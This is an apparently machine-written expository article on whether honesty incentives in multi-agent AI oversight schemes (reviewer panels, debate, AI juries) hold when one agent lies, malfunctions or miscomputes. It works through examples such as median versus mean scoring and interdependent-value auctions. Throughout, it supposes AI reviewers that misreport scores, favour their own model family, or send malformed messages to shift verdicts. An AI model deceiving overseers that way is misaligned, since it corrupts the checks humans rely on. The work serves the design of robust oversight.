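# Do honesty incentives in multi-agent AI oversight survive one dishonest agent?

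## What an honesty guarantee assumes about the other agents

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work a human cannot fully check. Many proposals give some of the checking to other AI systems: one model reviews another's code, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, or a panel of models scores the same answer. Designers of these schemes often try to prove that each model does best for itself by reporting honestly. The proofs use tools from mechanism design, a branch of economic theory about choosing rules for participants with private information and their own aims. Many of the proofs assume that the other agents are honest too, and a single dishonest agent violates that assumption.

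### Why overseers use several agents

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or work outside the reviewer's expertise. Automatic tests do not solve these problems, because many tasks are too fuzzy to specify exactly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) concludes that judging an autonomous agent's full output requires some human judgment and is very difficult even for an expert. Oversight therefore has to stay reliable when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses, a requirement stated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

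A second model can reduce how much a human has to check. If a reviewer model flags one line of a long program as leaking a password, the human only has to read that line. But the human now relies on the reviewer, and cannot fully check it either. If the reviewer doesn't flag the line, nobody may ever look at it, so designers care about how the reviewer is rewarded for reporting problems.

Elaborate versions of these schemes remain proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. But simple panels of AI judges already do evaluation work. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score AI-written medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median of the five scores for each kind.

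### Mechanisms, types, reports and equilibria

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines an outcome and each agent's reward from the agents' reports or actions. An agent's type is whatever it privately knows or wants, such as the bugs a code reviewer has found. A report is what the agent tells the mechanism about its type, whether true or false. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) describes the simplest design, the direct mechanism, in which each agent states its type and the planner chooses the outcome assuming that everyone is telling the truth.

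An AI agent's type has to include more than its information. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) define the type to include the agent's preferences, the actions it can carry out, and its beliefs about the other agents. They offer two readings of "preferences", and the mathematics works with either. On the literal reading, training has left the model optimising for something, even if nobody knows exactly what. On the other, "preferences" is shorthand for choices coherent enough that an observer can describe them as if the model were maximising some quantity.

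A strategic agent does whatever best serves its own preferences under the mechanism. Its strategy is a rule that assigns a report to each type it might have. A set of strategies, one per agent, is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its strategy while all the others keep theirs. To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, a theorist shows that no agent can gain by lying while all the others are honest. The proof does not establish what an honest agent should do if another agent lies.

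### Three strengths of guarantee

Agent $i$'s type is $\theta_i$, the other agents' types are $\theta_{-i}$, and the full list is $\theta$. The function $f$ turns a list of reports into an outcome, including rewards, and $u_i$ is the value of that outcome to agent $i$. Each condition below compares the true report $\theta_i$, on the left, with a false report $\theta_i'$, on the right, and must hold for every such pair.

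Bayesian incentive compatibility:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\left[u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\left[u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta)\right]$$

Honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and given that the others report honestly.

Ex-post incentive compatibility:

$$u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta)\;\ge\;u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta_{-i}$$

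Honesty is best whatever the others' true types are, provided that they report them honestly.

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility:

$$u_i(f(\theta_i,r_{-i}),\theta)\;\ge\;u_i(f(\theta_i',r_{-i}),\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta_{-i}\text{ and every }r_{-i}$$

Honesty is best whatever the others report, true or false.

The Bayesian and ex-post conditions use the symbol $\theta_{-i}$ both for what the other agents know and for the reports they submit to $f$, and so assume that those agents are honest. The dominant-strategy condition uses a separate symbol, $r_{-i}$, for the others' reports and allows those reports to be anything.

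Textbook versions often don't show this difference. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the dominant-strategy condition for agents whose payoff from an outcome depends only on their own type, so the others' types affect them only through reports. Bergemann and Morris therefore treat the strict forms of the ex-post and dominant-strategy conditions as equivalent in such settings. They are no longer equivalent under interdependent values, where an outcome's value to one agent depends on what other agents know.

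*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014) calls dominant-strategy implementation "very robust" but does not credit Bayesian implementation with the same robustness. The multi-agent guarantee in Bergemann, Koh and Morris's framework is Bayesian. Each agent must expect, given its own beliefs, to do best by reporting its type truthfully and then taking the action the mechanism recommends, assuming every other agent does both. Bergemann, Koh and Morris say they would like mechanisms that depend less on the details of what agents believe about one another.

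A designer can sometimes replace a Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy one. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026) studies when every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type of each agent the same expected payoff and produces the same expected total surplus. Even where a counterpart exists, the designer has to find it and switch to it, because its existence doesn't make the original mechanism any less fragile.

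The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now counts questions of this sort as alignment research. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, covers how robust alignment proposals are to different equilibrium concepts, how different forms of misaligned incentives affect outcomes, and what "independent" has to mean in schemes where AI models monitor one another. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts total funding for the agenda at £27 million, and one of the first 60 grants supported the framework of Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

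### How an agent can deviate

A deviant agent departs from the behaviour that the guarantee assumes. Agents may deviate for different reasons, and the reason determines which remedies could work. Bergemann, Koh and Morris write an agent's payoff as the sum of its own stake in the outcome and the reward the designer sets, which is useful for distinguishing types of deviant.

Some deviants respond to the reward but have an unexpected stake. A code reviewer, for example, may want the reward for accurate verdicts but also prefer that code written by its own model family pass. A large enough reward for accuracy will outweigh that preference. In one of their examples, Bergemann, Koh and Morris choose rewards that cancel each agent's private stake altogether, reasoning that rewards for AI agents can be free to the designer and as large as needed. But the designer has to have allowed for the preference.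 An honesty proof covers only the types of agent on its list, and an agent of another type may gain by lying.

Other deviating agents do not respond to the reward. An agent may have a goal that outweighs any reward on offer, or the reward may not reach it. For example, once a model has finished training, its score can be recorded in a log file without affecting what the model does next, and a larger score would not affect it either.

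An agent can also malfunction without any aim. In the medical study by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, the model that wrote the answers returned nothing for 151 of 3,000 questions. Faults like that are easy to see, and the researchers excluded the blanks from the analysis. Faults that look like normal output are worse. One juror, Gemma3-27B, gave social-harm scores averaging 2.08 times the jury mean, and each score was a well-formed number. That scheme doesn't reward jurors for their scores, so it has no incentive that could be repaired.

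These cases can look identical to the overseer, because a false score of 10 is the same regardless of who sends it or why. Some theorists therefore ignore motive and look for a fault-tolerant equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy remains its best choice even if up to a set number of unidentified others behave arbitrarily.

When an agent deviates, incentive robustness means that the remaining agents still do best by being honest, and outcome robustness means that the overseer still gets the right answer, or nearly. A dominant-strategy guarantee provides incentive robustness against any false report, by definition. It does not guarantee outcome robustness, because the false report still goes into $f$ along with the true ones.

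### Three reviewers and a risk score

Suppose three AI reviewers rate the risk of a piece of software from 0 to 10. The first believes the right score is 4, the second 5 and the third 6, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to the score it believes is right. If all three report honestly, the mean and the median are both 5.

Reviewers have reason to stop reporting honestly when the overseer takes the mean of their reports. If three reviewers believe 4, 5 and 6, the one who believes 6 can report 9 and bring the mean to exactly 6. The one who believes 4 then has reason to drop its own report to 0, and so on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that when all the players want different outcomes, at most one of them reports a value between the ends of the scale in equilibrium. For these beliefs, their result gives reports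 of 0, 5 and 10. The mean is 5, so the overseer gets the right answer from two false reports because the beliefs happen to be symmetric. With beliefs of 4, 5 and 9, the equilibrium reports and their mean are the same, although honest reports would have averaged 6.

Under the median, honesty is a dominant strategy. The reviewer who believes 6 can't do better than report 6, whatever the other two report. If 6 lies between their reports, the honest report is itself the median and the reviewer gets what it wants. If both of the others report less than 6, the median is the higher of their two reports, and the reviewer can only lower it. If both report more, the reviewer can only raise the median. The argument holds whether or not the other reports are true. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the general version for any number of judges.

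Now let one reviewer deviate.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest: 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The reviewer who believes 6 reports 10: 4, 5, 10 | 6.33 | 5 |
| The reviewer who believes 4 reports 10: 10, 5, 6 | 7 | 6 |

Under the median rule, the two honest reviewers still do best by reporting honestly in both cases. The median stays the same only when the deviant is the reviewer who believes 6, because that reviewer was already above the middle and a higher report changes nothing. When the deviant is the reviewer who believes 4, their report moves from below the middle to above it, which raises the median. Even then, with one deviant among three reviewers, the median cannot leave the range between the two honest reports.

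Whether a reviewer would tell these lies depends on what it wants. The reviewer who believes 6 loses nothing by reporting 10, so a trivial outside motive could be enough to make it lie. The reviewer who believes 4 is worse off if it lies, because the outcome moves from 5 to 6, further from the 4 it was assumed to want. A strategic agent with those preferences would never do that. But an agent that believes 4 and wants the score to be as high as possible would, because 10 is its dominant report. Under the median, an agent's best report is the outcome it wants, which equals its belief only because the example assumed so.

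Real panels have the same weakness. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa write that their five-model jury tolerates one or two unreliable jurors on each kind of harm. With two bad jurors out of five, the median does stay between the lowest and highest honest scores, but this protects the verdict only if the honest scores are close together. Their system flags an answer as critical when any median reaches 0.4. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 have a median of 0.3, so the answer passes. If the juror at 0.1 submits 1.0 instead, the median becomes 0.5, so a single bad juror has changed the verdict. We should also expect honest scores to be widely spread, since Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a measurement by Nasser that found almost no agreement between AI judges on absolute scores.

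*DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, uses the median of three AI judges' scores for a similar reason. If one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the median is one of the other two scores, though whether that judge is strict or lenient determines which one. When the benchmark excludes a judge from the same vendor as the tested model, it averages the other two scores, so half of either remaining judge's error carries into the result.

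Li and colleagues point out that a weighted mean is the optimal estimate under standard statistical assumptions if every agent is truthful. A designer who picks the median to protect against dishonest agents therefore gives up some accuracy when the agents are honest.

The median's guarantee also weakens when the panel judges several linked quantities at once. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and total output, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the median output per worker (106,000 euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. They prove that for linked problems like this one, no rule that accepts every consistent set of judgments and treats judges and answers even-handedly can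 be both consistent and safe from strategic misreporting. A panel that rates a likelihood, a severity, and a risk defined as their product has the same problem, so its designer must either publish risk ratings that don't equal likelihood times severity or give up one of the other requirements.

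## Ex-post and dominant-strategy guarantees compared

The median rule makes honesty a dominant strategy for the reviewers. Many other mechanisms offer only an ex-post guarantee, which assumes that the other agents are honest. In the simplest settings, the ex-post guarantee implies the dominant-strategy one, so honesty remains optimal even if other agents lie. Oversight by AI agents often doesn't meet the conditions for this implication.

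### When the two guarantees coincide

Suppose an overseer has one task to give to one of two AI agents. The task is worth $s_1$ to agent 1 and $s_2$ to agent 2. Both values lie between 0 and 10, and each agent knows only its own. Both agents report a number, and the agent with the higher report wins the task and gives up reward equal to the lower report. This is a second-price, or Vickrey, auction. It is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and reduces each agent's reward by the amount its presence lowers the others' total reported value.

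If $s_1$ is 6 and agent 2 reports 5, agent 1 gains 1 by reporting honestly. The gain is the same whether agent 2 values the task at 5 or values it at 0 and is lying, because agent 1's payoff doesn't depend on agent 2's true value.

The general argument works the same way. Take any list of reports $r_{-i}$ from the other agents. In a direct mechanism the available reports are the possible types, so there is some list of types for which $r_{-i}$ would be the truth. The ex-post condition covers that list too, so honesty is agent $i$'s best reply when the others have the types $r_{-i}$ and report them. If agent $i$'s payoff depends only on its own type, we can swap the others' types for any other types without changing the payoff, and the condition becomes

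$$u_i(f(\theta_i,r_{-i}),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(f(\theta_i',r_{-i}),\theta_i)\quad\text{for every }r_{-i}$$

This is the dominant-strategy condition. Every lie the others could tell was already on the list of honest profiles, as somebody else's truth.

The swap requires private values, meaning that each agent's payoff from an outcome depends only on its own type. The argument also requires that every available message be the honest report of some type and that the overseer compute $f$ correctly.

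### A task whose value depends on both agents

Now suppose each agent has seen different evidence, called its signal, about how rewarding the task will be. The task is worth $s_1+0.5s_2$ to agent 1 and $s_2+0.5s_1$ to agent 2, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their signals. The agent with the higher report still wins, but it pays 1.5 times the lower report. That price is what the task would be worth to the winner if its signal equaled the loser's.

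When agent 2 is honest, agent 1's gain from winning is

$$s_1+0.5s_2-1.5s_2=s_1-s_2$$

This is positive exactly when $s_1$ is the higher signal, which is also when an honest report wins. An agent with the lower signal could win only by exaggerating, and would then pay more than the task is worth to it. Honesty is therefore ex-post optimal for every pair of signals.

If agent 2 reports some other number $r_2$, agent 1's gain from winning becomes $s_1+0.5s_2-1.5r_2$. The table shows three cases in which agent 1's signal is 6.

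| Agent 2's signal | Agent 2's report | Task's value to agent 1 | Price to agent 1 | Agent 1's gain if honest | Agent 1's best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 | Above 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 | Below 5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 0 (does not win) | Above 6.5, for a gain of 0.75 |

When agent 2 has a signal of 0 but reports 5, an honest agent 1 wins a task worth 6 and pays 7.5, so it would have done better to report less than 5 and lose. But if agent 2's report of 5 is true, agent 1 should win. Agent 1 can't see agent 2's signal, and no single report is best in both cases, so it has no dominant strategy.

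Agent 2 loses nothing by this lie, since it fails to get the task whether it reports 0 or 5. The overseer loses nothing either if agent 1 stays honest, because agent 1 still gets the task, which is worth 6 to agent 1 and only 3 to agent 2. But the lie makes staying honest against agent 1's own interest. If agent 1 expects the lie and reports 3, agent 2 wins and pays 4.5 for a task worth 3 to it.

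*Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) concludes that the ex-post guarantee is the strongest available in such auctions, because this overcharging prevents truthful bidding from being a dominant strategy. The usual promise that an honest bidder never loses by taking part fails for the same reason. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, write that in general no efficient mechanism gives players dominant strategies when values are interdependent.

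Even slight interdependence between agents' values rules out the dominant-strategy guarantee. Bergemann and Morris analyze a public project whose value to each agent is its own type plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the others' types. With suitably adjusted VCG payments, honesty is ex-post optimal for every $\gamma\ge 0$ but is a dominant strategy only at $\gamma=0$.

An ex-post guarantee also allows dishonest equilibria. In the task example, suppose agent 1 always reports 10 and agent 2 always reports 0. Agent 1 gets the task for nothing. Agent 2 could compete only by reporting 10 as well, and would then pay 15, the most the task could be worth. Neither agent can gain by changing its report, whatever the signals, so this too is an ex-post equilibrium, and the overseer learns nothing from the reports. Chung and Ely observe that such mechanisms generally have a vast number of ex-post equilibria,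 most of them inefficient.

There is a partial remedy with two bidders. An agent with a signal of 0 knows that the task is worth at most 5 to it, so raising its report above 3.33 can only add wins at a price above 5. A strategic agent that cares only about the task has no reason to make such a report. Chung and Ely prove that if both agents discard reports of this kind, then discard any that become pointless as a result, and so on, only the honest equilibrium survives. Their condition, which the task example satisfies, is that raising an agent's own signal can lift its value above the other's but never drop it below. The false report of 5 is among the first reports discarded. Agent 1 can rule it out if it knows that agent 2 is strategic and wants only the task, but not if agent 2 may be deviant.

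### Messages that no honest agent would send

Private values don't make the two guarantees equivalent if an agent can send a message that is not a possible type. In the earlier example, the overseer takes the median of three reviewers' scores. If it instead averages the remaining two whenever one reviewer returns a blank, honesty is still best when the other reviewers are honest, whatever their scores, because honest reviewers never return blanks. But if the third reviewer does return a blank, the final score becomes a mean, which gives the others an incentive to exaggerate. A reviewer who believes 6 and faces a report of 5 gets a final score of 5.5 by being honest and 6 by reporting 7.

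Language models produce free text, so their possible messages far outnumber the types a designer would write down. These messages include refusals, malformed scores and text addressed to whichever model reads the reports next. An honesty proof restricted to well-formed reports does not cover these cases.

The overseer can restore the equivalence by counting every possible output as some ordinary report. If a blank counts as a 10, the median rule applies to it like any other 10, and honesty is again a dominant strategy for the other two reviewers. The blank can still change the final score, just as a false report of 10 can.

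### When the agents run the mechanism

Oversight schemes may also use AI agents to run the mechanism itself, for example to summarise other agents' findings, pass messages between them, or add up the scores. The dominant-strategy proof does not cover an agent that does this work wrongly.

In the earlier private-values auction, the true values are 6 and 3, and the rule charges the winner 3. If a third agent calculates the price and charges the winner's own report instead, an honest winner pays 6 for a task worth 6 and gains nothing, whereas a report of 3.5 would have won the task and gained 2.5. No report by the other bidder could have made a false report more profitable than an honest one. The honesty proof no longer applies because it covers only the original $f$, which the third agent has changed.

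In *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, Shneidman and Parkes (2004) study how to give agents a reason to do such work correctly. They start with a centrally run mechanism in which honesty is already a dominant strategy, and have the agents run it instead. They require that no agent gain by misreporting its information, tampering with messages, or running a different calculation from the one specified. They call an agent faithful if it follows the whole specification. As a case study, they extend a mechanism for routing traffic between the separately run networks of the internet.

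An ex-post guarantee is weaker than a dominant-strategy one. *Overcoming rational manipulation in mechanism implementation* introduces a way to prove that honest reporting and correct computation together form an ex-post equilibrium. *M-DPOP*, an algorithm that lets agents solve a joint planning problem with VCG payments to a central bank, guarantees that no agent can gain by deviating alone, whatever the other agents' private information. This guarantee holds for an agent only if every other agent follows the algorithm, so once one agent runs the wrong calculation, it no longer covers the others, even if all of them have private values.

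Newer designs distribute more of the computation. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) replaces the central calculation with $N+1$ distributed optimisations for $N$ agents, because the agents are unwilling to send their full cost functions to a central authority. Each agent communicates only with its neighbours. This keeps more information private, but agents now supply intermediate results as well as reports, and a dishonest agent can falsify both.

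Even with a trustworthy central computer, VCG's guarantee requires the mechanism to find the best outcome, which is intractable for many complex problems. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2007) points out that if the designer substitutes an approximate algorithm, agents may gain by lying in ways that exploit the approximation. An overseer that asks a language model to choose the best combination of reports is using such an algorithm.

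### Paying honest agents when others deviate

A designer can sometimes turn an ordinary equilibrium into a dominant-strategy one by promising rewards that never have to be paid if everyone complies. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an example in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent who is alone on a provider gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much (3 or 2).

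The designer wants agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 an extra 10 if both end up on the fast provider, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both end up on the slow one. Each agent now does best on its intended provider whatever the other does, so they choose different providers and the designer owes neither payment.

For a finite game in which the agents know one another's payoffs and each has at least two strategies, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the minimum cost of making a chosen set of strategies dominant, with $n$ agents, is

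$$g_1+g_2+\dots+g_n$$

Here $g_i$ is the most that agent $i$ could gain in the original game by switching from its chosen strategy while the others keep theirs. In an equilibrium no agent can gain by switching, so the cost is zero. If an agent deviates anyway, the designer owes compensation to the agents that did not. That may be acceptable in AI oversight, where rewards can cost the designer little.

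The difficulty is knowing when to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the designer observes what each agent does, and they show that the zero-cost result does not hold in general when agents have private information, though it does hold for the ex-post equilibria of some VCG auctions. In the interdependent task example, the overseer sees a report of 5 and cannot tell whether the signal behind it was 5 or 0. To compensate agent 1 for the lie, it would first have to learn the true signal, perhaps from a later audit.

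### Why designers settle for ex-post guarantees

Ex-post guarantees became popular because, unlike Bayesian guarantees, they don't depend on what each agent believes about the others, which a designer rarely knows. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) takes up the economist Robert Wilson's complaint that game theory treats too much as common knowledge, such as one agent's probability estimates about another's preferences. The complaint applies at least as well to AI systems, since an overseer has little access to one model's predictions about another.

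Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), ask when a mechanism that must work for all beliefs has to satisfy the ex-post condition. If honesty is best against every list of true types, it is also best on average over those lists, whatever probabilities an agent assigns to them. Conversely, for an agent that is certain of the others' types, the Bayesian condition is the ex-post condition at one list of types. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under every belief, including certainty, only if the ex-post condition holds at every list.

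This reasoning works when the designer has fixed a single outcome for each list of types. Bergemann and Morris show that it also works when several outcomes are acceptable, provided that payments add to or subtract from an agent's payoff one for one and the designer can set them without restriction. It can fail otherwise, including in some cases where payments must balance. Schemes that make one AI agent's reward another's loss require such a balance, so their designers cannot assume that the equivalence holds.

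The beliefs in this result are about types, meaning what the other agents know or want. Each agent may be completely wrong about these, but it still expects the others to follow the equilibrium and report honestly. A mechanism can therefore be robust in Bergemann and Morris's sense and still give an honest agent reason to lie if a single other agent lies.

Under private values, the same reasoning leads to dominant strategies, because the ex-post and dominant-strategy conditions coincide. The reasoning does not cover a designer who wants to maximise something, such as revenue, rather than achieve a fixed outcome. An auctioneer might earn more with a complicated auction that exploits the bidders' beliefs. Chung and Ely argue in *Foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2007) that a seller has a reason to choose a dominant-strategy auction if they know little about the bidders' beliefs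 and judge each auction by how it does under the least favourable ones. Chen and Li, in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2018), extend the argument beyond the sale of a single item, for agents with private values and under technical conditions on the incentive constraints.

*(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019) uses side bets to criticise Chung and Ely's defence. Two bidders who disagree about each other's values would both accept a bet on them, and a seller who arranges the bet can profit from the disagreement. A dominant-strategy auction gives up that profit. This objection matters less for an overseer than for a seller, because an overseer wants the right answer and has little use for revenue from bets between its models. But the whole dispute concerns private values. When one agent's evidence affects another's payoff, an efficient dominant-strategy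 mechanism is generally not available.

### When even ex-post guarantees are impossible

The ex-post guarantee also has limits. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) study settings where each agent's private information has several dimensions, values are interdependent, and the designer can use payments. They prove that for generic preferences (all but exceptional cases), the only deterministic rules with an ex-post equilibrium are constant ones. A constant rule picks the same outcome whatever the agents report, so it is useless for oversight.

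Suppose two AI reviewers each have evidence about how likely a bug is to occur and how much damage it would do. Their reports determine whether the overseer ships the program. A reviewer's payment can depend on the decision and on the other reviewer's report, but its own report can affect the payment only through the decision. Otherwise, the reviewer would pick whichever report paid more.

The decision switches between shipping and holding along a line of combinations of likelihood and damage. Reviewer 1 must be indifferent between shipping and holding at every point on this line, or it could gain by shading its report to change the decision. The line must therefore follow the rate at which reviewer 1 itself trades likelihood against damage. Reviewer 2's incentives constrain the same switching points, and reviewer 2's payoff also depends on reviewer 1's evidence. Jehiel and colleagues show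 that these constraints can all hold only if certain rates of trade-off between pieces of information are the same for all the agents, a condition that generic preferences do not satisfy.

AI reviewers fit much of this description. What a model knows about a program is hard to reduce to one number, and one model's findings often change how much another should care about the outcome. But the theorem does not apply to rules that randomise, and useful ex-post mechanisms exist when signals are one-dimensional, as in the task example. Bergemann and Morris list further exceptions with multi-dimensional signals, including symmetric settings and settings in which nobody cares what the others receive, which Bikhchandani studied for private goods.

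The list of exceptions also includes agents with common interests. If all the reviewers want what the overseer wants, each does best by reporting the truth when the others do, however complicated the information. This exception is of limited use for oversight because a single reviewer with a different goal ends the common interest, and that is the case the overseer is worried about.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) finds that when signals are multi-dimensional, efficient mechanisms exist only in exceptional cases, such as private values or symmetry, even if the designer asks only for a Bayesian guarantee. A designer can instead use posterior implementation, which requires each strategy to be optimal given only what the mechanism reveals. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) shows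 by example that this can be possible where ex-post implementation is not. Another option is to accept nearly optimal outcomes. *The Robustness of Robust Implementation* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris, 2010) finds that guarantees of such outcomes survive small changes to the setting, while exact ex-post guarantees do not.

### Whether people play their dominant strategies

Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, agents may not choose it. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested this with 159 people at Texas A&M University. In each round the experimenters matched two "workers" with a "staffer", who stood in for the designer. Each worker had a private type, beginner or expert with equal probability, and reported one or the other. The reports determined each worker's task and salary. The staffer earned 5 points if both reports were true, 3 if one was, and 1 if neither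 was.

Honesty was a dominant strategy for everyone. For beginners, claiming to be an expert was also a dominant strategy, because the claim never changed the beginner's own payoff. It raised the other worker's payoff from 2 to 4. Two honest beginners got 2 points each. If both lied, they got 4 each and the staffer's payoff fell. If only one lied, the liar still got 2, the honest worker got 4, and the staffer's payoff fell from 5 to 3. The designer got the wrong answer in that case even though the honest worker had no reason to regret its honesty.

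Brown and colleagues ran four versions of the game. In two, the workers chose between neutral labels such as "Option A". In the other two, they had to type a statement such as "I am a beginner", so a false report was an explicit lie. One version of each type also let workers decline to answer.

| Version | Honest reports by beginners | Honest reports by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20.2% | 99.1% |
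| Typed statements | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Neutral labels, may decline to answer | 26.5% | 100% |
| Typed statements, may decline to answer | 51.1% | 97.2% |

The option to decline is an example of a message that no honest type would send. If one worker declines, a beginner who told the truth gets 4 points and a beginner who lied gets 2, so lying is no longer a dominant strategy and honesty is the only one left. The equilibrium in which everybody claims to be an expert is still an ex-post equilibrium, because nobody declines in it. Following an older result by Repullo, Brown and colleagues prove that in a setting like theirs, any mechanism with an ex-post equilibrium that gives the designer what it wants also has one that gives the workers what they want.

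Giving workers the option to decline, which made honesty the only dominant strategy, had little effect. With neutral labels, beginners lied 12 percentage points less often when they had the option, a difference that was not statistically significant. Compared with the neutral version without the option, typed statements reduced lying by 45 points when workers could not decline and by 40 points when they could. Brown and colleagues caution against calling the liars irrational. Workers declined to answer less than 5% of the time, so the expected cost of lying was between 5 and 9 cents, far less than two cooperating workers could gain.

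Experts, who stood to lose by lying, almost always told the truth. The failures came from agents that lost little or nothing by lying, a situation that the standard definition of a dominant strategy permits. Novikov describes a common workaround in control theory, the "benevolence hypothesis", which assumes that an agent with several equally good options picks the one the designer prefers. Where that assumption is unsafe, the designer can add a small bonus for the preferred action. In the workers' game, a half-point bonus for reporting "beginner" would make honesty strictly better for beginners without tempting experts to lie. It would not deter a worker who cared about the 2 points its partner would gain from the lie.

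Typed statements worked because people dislike lying. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 90 papers, with about 40,000 subjects in 47 countries, in which people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A language model's reluctance to lie depends on how its developers trained it, so a designer would have to measure that reluctance for each model and could not rely on it in a model whose training had gone wrong.

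## How one false report leads other agents to misreport

When a mechanism has only an ex-post guarantee, one agent's lie can give the others reason to lie too. The size and direction of their lies depend on how much each agent's payoff varies with what the others know. In a well-studied model of a public project, each agent lies just enough to cancel the effect of the other lies on its own payoff. A false report made for this purpose is a corrective misreport.

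### The public project, step by step

The model comes from Bergemann and Morris. An overseer could use it to decide how large a security review to run. Each of $n$ agents has a type $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, which is its own evidence in favour of a large review. If the review has size $x$ and agent $i$ receives a payment $t_i$ (negative if it gives up reward), its payoff is

$$u_i=\Big(\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j\Big)x+t_i$$

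The number $\gamma$ measures interdependence. At $\gamma=0$ an agent cares only about its own evidence, and at $\gamma=1$ it gives everyone's evidence equal weight.

A review of size $x$ costs the overseer $x^2/2$. The overseer wants the size that maximises the agents' total value minus this cost, and it has only the reports $\theta_i'$ to go on. Treating them as true, it chooses

$$x=A\sum_i\theta_i',\qquad A=1+\gamma(n-1)$$

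and sets the payments

$$t_i=-A\Big(\gamma\,\theta_i'\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j'+\tfrac12(\theta_i')^2\Big)$$

Suppose agent $i$ raises its report slightly. The review grows, which is worth $\theta_i+\gamma\sum\theta_j$ to the agent per unit of report, leaving out the common factor $A$. The agent also gives up more reward, at a rate of $\theta_i'+\gamma\sum\theta_j'$. The gain depends on the other agents' true types, but the price depends on what they reported. The agent does best where the two rates are equal:

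$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}(\theta_j-\theta_j')$$

If all the other agents are honest, their misreports sum to zero and an agent's best report is the truth. If the others have over-reported by 0.4 in total and $\gamma$ is 0.2, its best report is 0.08 below the truth. Economists call such misreports strategic substitutes, because when others over-report more, an agent has reason to under-report.

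### The contraction property

Honesty is an ex-post equilibrium of this mechanism for every $\gamma\ge 0$, but rational agents might also reach other outcomes. Bergemann and Morris therefore ask which reports are rationalizable. A report is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other agents' types and reports, where the belief allows only reports that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on without end.

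At the start, any report between 0 and 1 is possible, so no agent can be wrong by more than 1. The best-response formula then implies that no rational agent misreports by more than $\gamma(n-1)$. If everyone knows that, no one misreports by more than $(\gamma(n-1))^2$, and after $k$ rounds of this reasoning the limit is $(\gamma(n-1))^k$. With five agents and $\gamma=0.2$, the limits are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, falling below 0.01 in round 21. Truth is the only report that survives every round whenever

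$$\gamma<\frac{1}{n-1}$$

This inequality is a special case of the contraction property. For any set of reports that the agents might send, including some false ones, the property requires at least one agent to have a false report in the set whose error is too large for the others' possible misreports to offset. If that agent has over-reported, for instance, the value implied by all the reports together is also too high from its point of view, whatever the others know and say. The agent gains by moving its report towards the truth, so the false report drops out of the set. When interdependence varies between pairs of agents, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute $\gamma$ values is below 1.

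The condition is harder to meet on large panels. Five agents need $\gamma$ below 0.25, but eleven need it below 0.1.

Above the threshold, two agents with opposite evidence can have identical reasons to act. With five agents and $\gamma=0.25$, an agent with a type of 0.9 may be convinced that the other four have types of 0.1, while an agent with a type of 0.1 may be convinced that the other four have types of 0.9. The review is worth exactly 1 per unit of size to both, so no mechanism can rule out that they behave alike. Bergemann and Morris prove that asking for messages more elaborate than a single number does not help.

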